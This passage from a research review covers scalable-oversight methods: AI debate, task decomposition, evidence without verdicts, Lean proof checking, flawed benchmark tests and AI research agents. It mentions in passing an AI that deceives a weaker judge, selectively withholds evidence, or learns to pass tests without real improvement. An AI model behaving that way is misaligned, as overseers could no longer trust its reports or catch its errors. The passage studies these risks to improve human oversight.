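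At least with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because persuasion helped the side with the truth more than the other side, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Accuracy also fell when Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards that didn't depend on the facts.

#### How large the truth's advantage is

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, as in chess. If the debater with the correct answer has a rating *d* points higher than the opponent, the judge chooses the correct answer with probability

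1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

When two copies of the same model debate, any lead must come from the side each one argues. An accuracy of 88% corresponds to a lead of about 346 points for the debater with the right answer. If the other debater were 200 points more skilled, and the effects of skill and truth simply added up, the lead would shrink to 146 points and accuracy would drop to about 70%. A skill gap of 346 points would erase the lead, which is why the method uses equally capable models.

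The size of the advantage also depends on the judge. More capable AI judges were more accurate at every level of debater skill, so the advantage could shrink on questions further beyond the judge's understanding. Recchia and colleagues recommend an approach by Joshua Engels and others (2025), which treats oversight as a game between a judge and a stronger model that may be trying to deceive. Researchers can then ask what advantages the rules give the judge and whether these will last as the capability gap widens.

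The story experiments tested only one kind of gap between experts and judges, because the experts differed mainly in having read the story. A judge who hasn't read a story can usually understand a quotation from it, but one who doesn't know any topology may not understand the decisive step in a proof, even if a debater quotes it.

#### Debate against simply asking

An AI that could read the stories and answered directly got 92.5% of such questions right, while people judging debates got 88%. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions, but anyone who trusted the AI would have had little reason to hold a debate.

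A defender of debate would reply that the 92.5% assumes the AI is trying to answer correctly. Debate is meant for situations where nobody can assume this or check the AI's accuracy against reference answers. Consultancy is an extreme case, because the expert is wrong half the time and deferring to it is no better than tossing a coin. Real models are right far more often, which makes deference more tempting and harder to improve on. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method did better than people who saw the answer a leading model had chosen for itself.

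Debate may still help identify which verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. A developer could train a model on these verdicts and send the other questions to someone who has read the story.

#### What the debaters and the judge bring with them

Both studies relied on quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was correct. In a debate about the flat, software could serve the same purpose by checking every quotation against the official text of the Act. A debater who claimed that specific performance is discretionary would then lose to one who quoted the amended section.

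The case of the contract older than the amendment is harder. If both debaters learned the 2022 ruling as settled law, it may be that neither mentions that the Supreme Court recalled it, even though one of them would win by doing so. Debate gives a model an incentive to reveal information it has, but it can't supply a fact that neither debater has. The most common cause of error in the experiments was a less extreme version of this problem, in which the debater with the correct answer failed to use the best evidence even though it was in the story.

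The judges also had no reason to favour either answer at the start. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge's initial estimate was between 45% and 55%. A lawyer who learned the old rule as a student would start much closer to certainty, and might look for support for that rule in the debate. The experiments don't show how much debate would help a judge who started with such a belief. Even judges with no strong initial belief sometimes stopped too soon. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, they had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could respond to their final reasoning.

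In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges who could question the AI debaters after each round were exactly as accurate as those who only read the transcript.

### Dividing the question

In debate, a judge decides a whole question. Another approach is to divide the question into parts that are each easy to check. For the flat, the parts might be when the parties signed the contract, what the Act required on that date, and whether an exception applies. But someone has to divide the question properly. If no part covers whether the 2022 ruling still stands, the lawyer can answer every part correctly and still give bad advice. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, subtasks about gardening had left out the malicious link.

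In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) adapted both methods from Xu and colleagues' study and tested them on a much larger scale, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions included whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted.

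For the first method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers with a reason for each. The researchers showed them in random order and hid the model's confidence, so that people wouldn't simply pick the answer it favoured. For the second, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks and attempted each one several times. Where its attempts agreed, it filled in an answer that the participant could edit, and it left the other subtasks blank. It also explained why each subtask mattered, to keep participants focused on the original question.

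| Accuracy of participants | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Suggested answers, questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks, questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time, so people would have done better accepting its answers than choosing among its suggestions. People with subtasks did about a point better than Gemini alone, which was right about 63.4% of the time, but still worse than Sonnet.

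In the table, "wrong" refers to the questions that a model got wrong when it answered by itself. The drop from 36.7% to 20.6% is close to a fall in the catch rate, because someone who knows the right answer would have rejected the model's wrong one, although the researchers never showed participants the model's own answer and asked them to accept or reject it. The drop doesn't measure how often people followed bad advice, because the advice they saw could differ from the model's own answer. On some factual questions, for example, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they gave advice.

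With either kind of help, people's mistakes became more like the model's. Without help, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, but with Sonnet's suggestions this share fell to about 7%. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points, so their overall accuracy fell only slightly. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that its judges had become much less useful as a check on the model.

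The robot tasks show the same effect more directly. When a detailed plan was unsafe, people without help recognised this 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks. People with help did become better at approving safe plans.

#### How the help misled people

Including the right answer among the suggestions did not ensure that people chose it. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about deception and 16% of the time on the questions about users' preferences.

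The subtasks often left people with little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. For one question about users' preferences, it generated subtasks on which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and filled in the same reply for both. These looked like separate reasons to choose that reply but repeated a single opinion. All three participants who were given the subtasks chose that reply, while all three who worked without help chose the other one, which the user had preferred.

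Dividing a question could also lose a correct answer that the model had. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct. But participants saw only its subtasks, and each of them started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in. The participants gave three different wrong directors. One of three people without help found the right director.

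The comparison has some weaknesses. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't confirm that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They tested each method with only one model, so subtasks may have done better than suggestions because of the model rather than the method. The effects also varied widely between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, but suggested answers lowered it by 26 points on factual questions that called for a web search.

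Combining people's answers with the models' afterwards didn't solve the problem. Always picking the correct answer when either Sonnet or unassisted people had given it would have raised accuracy to 78%. The researchers tried many rules for choosing between the two, most of them based on confidence. Even the best rule for each combination of task and settings was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources.

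### Showing evidence without a verdict

In all these experiments, the help that worked best gave people something they could check for themselves, such as a passage in a story or a bug in a program. Help that included a conclusion tended to sway people towards it. An assistant could therefore present the evidence without stating its conclusion.

An earlier fact-checking study by Rishub Jain, who also led the newer project, and others gives some support to this. According to Shi and colleagues, people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. When they also saw the verdict, they relied on the AI too much.

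*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a legal use of a similar idea. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, so someone has to check the claimant's documents without an opponent to point out problems. The study's AI assistant cited the passages relevant to each legal requirement. People who used it finished 24 to 34% faster than people working alone. They also made 62% fewer errors about how much the debtor owed when the lender wrote off the debt, 47% fewer about the last payment and the time limit for suing, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. This comparison doesn't establish that the reviewers improved on the AI's own conclusions.

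Checking debt documents suits this kind of help because the answer is usually in the file and a reviewer can recognise it. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, people could find material relevant to the questions about surgery and evidence law without understanding what it implied.

Withholding the verdict also leaves the AI to choose what evidence the judge sees. If an assistant wrongly treats the 2022 ruling as good law, it may show the lawyer the ruling and several articles that cite it, all genuine, but leave out the order that recalled it. She would form her own opinion from that evidence and make the same mistake. To measure how often this happens, researchers could give some judges evidence that the AI chose and others evidence that a specialist chose, then compare how many of the AI's errors each group catches.

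## Checks that do not rest on a judge's opinion

With a critic, a debate or a selection of evidence, the lawyer still has to decide which answer is right, but some claims can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. If the model predicts that the court will hear the buyer's case by March, she can wait until March and see whether it does. If the model writes a program to calculate the interest the seller owes, she can run the program on an example she has worked out by hand.

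Neither the judge nor the model controls the outcome of a check that does not rest on the judge's opinion, so the check can expose an error that both of them make. People still have to set up the check, and a wrong claim can pass if they do it badly.

| Check | What it compares | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Each step with the rules of logic | A formal statement that says what they meant |
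| Running code | The program's output with the expected output | Test cases and correct expected outputs |
| Experiment | A prediction with a measurement | A fair comparison and enough data |
| Forecast | A stated probability with what happens | A precise question, many forecasts and time |

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. Because the kernel is small, specialists can examine it closely. They can't prove that it is perfect, but as with the circularity objection, it only has to be independent of the error it is checking for.

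Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The definition is that a whole number *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The proof has four steps:

1. *m* is even, so *m* = 2*a* for some whole number *a*.
2. *n* is even, so *n* = 2*b* for some whole number *b*.
3. Therefore *m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*).
4. *a* + *b* is a whole number, so *m* + *n* is even.

If step 3 ended in 2*ab* instead, the kernel would reject the proof, however well written it was.

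If the person who typed the definition allowed *k* to be a fraction, then 3 would be even, because 3 = 2 × 1.5, and so would every other whole number. The kernel would still accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem would no longer distinguish even numbers from odd ones.

A similar mistake could make a famous problem look solved. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the definition of "prime" only required a number to be divisible by 1 and by itself, every positive whole number would be prime. The conjecture would then follow at once, because 4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5 and so on. The kernel has no record of what the author meant by "prime", so it can't detect this mistake, and someone has to read the definition to catch it.

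### Formal statements that say the wrong thing

Even specialists make such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand, without the proofs. They reviewed each translation and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The AI audits found nothing mathematically significant in 32 cases. In 11 cases, the translation was wrong despite the human review.

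In the remaining seven, the published theorem was false as stated, usually because a trivial assumption was missing. One theorem says that a certain probability is at most some multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number. If ℓ is 1, log ℓ is 0, but the probability is greater than 0. The theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2, which the paper doesn't state. An expert would probably assume this without noticing, but Lean requires someone to write it down.

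For the audits, the models were invited to test special cases and to look for a simple proof or disproof of the whole statement. A theorem that took experts a long paper to prove should not have a three-line proof, so finding one suggests that the Lean version is a different statement. The mathematicians could check such evidence for themselves, and they reviewed every finding before changing anything. Nobody has found another mistake since they published the collection, although the mathematicians and both models could all have missed one.

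Other collections have needed many corrections too. Browning and colleagues report that FormalConjectures contains 3,604 formal statements and that, by October 2026, its maintainers had accepted 511 fixes to statements that didn't mean what was intended. Some statements may have needed more than one fix, so these figures don't show that 14% were wrong.

A person also has to check what a proof assumes. Lean lets authors add their own axioms and leave placeholders for missing proofs. An author who added Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. LeanEval, a public leaderboard for proofs of the 50 theorems, therefore rejects proofs that use additional axioms.

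### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of these results that their own project had collected, and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result. They recommend distinguishing the formal statement in Lean from the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement claimed in the announcement. Lean's kernel checks only the proof of the formal statement, so people have to compare that statement with the theorem and the claimed achievement.

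The human reviewers also made mistakes. In one assessment, they objected to a formula that used a bar over a symbol to mean that an event did not happen. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the original.

The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

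Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and assumptions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

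A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long argument, but Lean's kernel would reject the proof if the next step depended on that sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable and worried mainly about those without Lean proofs. Even a manuscript whose main result has a valid Lean proof can contain a mistake, because the text and the code are separate documents.

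Later reviews found more errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool from Liu's own group, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions held after revision. The tool uses one model to propose errors and another to decide which are real.

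Liu's group also used OSVerify on an early draft of its own AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude and GPT models had found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found an error that affected three places. Passing those twelve rounds was therefore much weaker evidence than a single pass through the kernel would have been. OSVerify is also an AI judge, so its approval would not have proved the draft correct either.

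#### What remains for mathematicians to do

In September, OpenAI released a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Such disputes can easily arise, because a "solution" to equations of this kind can mean several different things. Browning and colleagues found that papers don't always make the intended meaning clear.

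On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released a short note and Lean code that reportedly runs to about 17 million lines. Nobody could read all of that carefully, but if Lean's kernel accepts the proof, people need to check only the statement, the definitions it depends on and the axioms to decide whether the hypothesis is true.

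Readers would have to study the argument itself to learn why the hypothesis is true or to use the method elsewhere. Some of the October manuscripts make this difficult. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

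### Running code, and errors in the expected answers

A test of a program covers only the cases someone thought to include, so it can miss defects like the silent ones that many participants missed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The expected answer can also be wrong. Suppose the lawyer works out that 100,000 rupees at 12% a year earns 986 rupees in 30 days, and tests the model's program against that figure. If the contract counts a year as 360 days, the interest is 1,000 rupees, and her test would reject a correct program.

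Tests that professional developers use have had the same problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must repair real software, and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole set is probably lower because OpenAI chose tasks with many failures, but at least about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) were flawed. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, so passing a test didn't always show that a model could solve a new problem.

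Mathematical reference answers can be just as unreliable. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. A model submits a short program, which a computer runs to obtain the answer. The scoring is therefore mechanical, but the problem's author decides which answer counts as correct.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, but had people review them before it changed the scores. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

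Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that every model's score rose on the corrected set while the rankings stayed broadly the same. Grading against the old reference answers had apparently marked some correct answers as wrong.

AI helped here by pointing out possible mistakes for experts to examine, but it could not flag a mistake that it shared with a problem's author. Proving each answer in Lean would catch such mistakes if the formal version of the problem was correct. Epoch AI had AI write 18 of the formal statements for a different set of 68 Lean problems, and it warned that they might contain errors because its staff are not Lean experts.

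### Experiments that ran correctly but answered little

An experiment compares a prediction with what happens, but a person has to choose a comparison that bears on the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can make such choices. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. They had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

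The agents did all of the engineering without help. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced their results. The researchers found no significant attempt to make the results look better than they were. Someone who checked the work only by running the code would have found few problems.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They gave these reasons:

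- The agents used small, hand-picked or artificial data without a good justification.
- The conclusions went beyond the evidence. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".
- The papers added little to existing work.
- The writing was so dense that the reviewers struggled to tell what the agents had found.

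The authors found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on these ideas after tests that were too small to be conclusive. Suppose a new method beats the old one 60% of the time, and an agent compares them 20 times. The agent might reasonably require 15 wins, because a method no better than the old one would win that often in only about 2% of such experiments. But the better method has only about a 13% chance of reaching 15 wins, so the experiment would usually miss the improvement. Rerunning the code on the same data would give the same result, and only someone who asked whether 20 comparisons were enough would notice the problem.

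AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as Kirgis and colleagues. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so the study provides no false alarm rate, and Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the agents' reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

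The study is very small, with two papers and five runs. The runs include two pilots and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The graders were co-authors of the study who had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Several of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Newer models might do better.

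Blind review by strangers would have avoided some of these biases, but it can be inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Forecasts

Forecasts have an advantage over questions with known answers because nobody can have learned the outcome from a text. A judge and a model may still share a wrong assumption, but the outcome will be evidence against both.

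Before running their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors to predict the results. The median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 30% forecast scores 0.3², or 0.09, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

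One good score proves little, because someone who gives an event a 30% chance already expects it not to happen. Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated requires many forecasts.

Other predictions did worse. Nine of the eleven people who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Most also expected the agents to select results that favoured their conclusions, but the researchers found the opposite tendency. Checking the forecasts about acceptance depended partly on opinion, because the outcome was a grade that somebody gave.

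Forecasts would inform the lawyer, but slowly. She could record the model's probability that a court will order the sale of the flat, and record its forecasts in her other clients' cases. But a forecast remains untested if the client settles, and the cases that reach court are probably the ones she thought strongest, so accurate forecasts in those cases might not show whether the model is right about the doubtful ones.

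### Where such checks run out

Testing many claims would take too long or put people at risk. Kirgis and colleagues limited themselves to two papers because an expert needed days to review each one. A trial of a new drug can take years, and a hospital can't test whether an AI's advice is dangerous by following it, because patients could die. In such cases, people have to rely on judgement, at least until better evidence arrives.

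When a test is easy to run, passing it can replace the original goal. Suppose the lawyer has an agent draft documents until the court's filing system accepts them. The system checks only that every box contains text and every attachment opens, so a claim under the wrong section of the Act would pass. If developers train a model on such test results, it may get better at passing the tests without getting better at law.

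Questions of value, such as the buyer's choice between the flat and the money, have no such check. A survey could find that buyers who got their flats were happier two years later than those who took damages, but no measurement can show how much weight that finding deserves if the buyer needs the money now.
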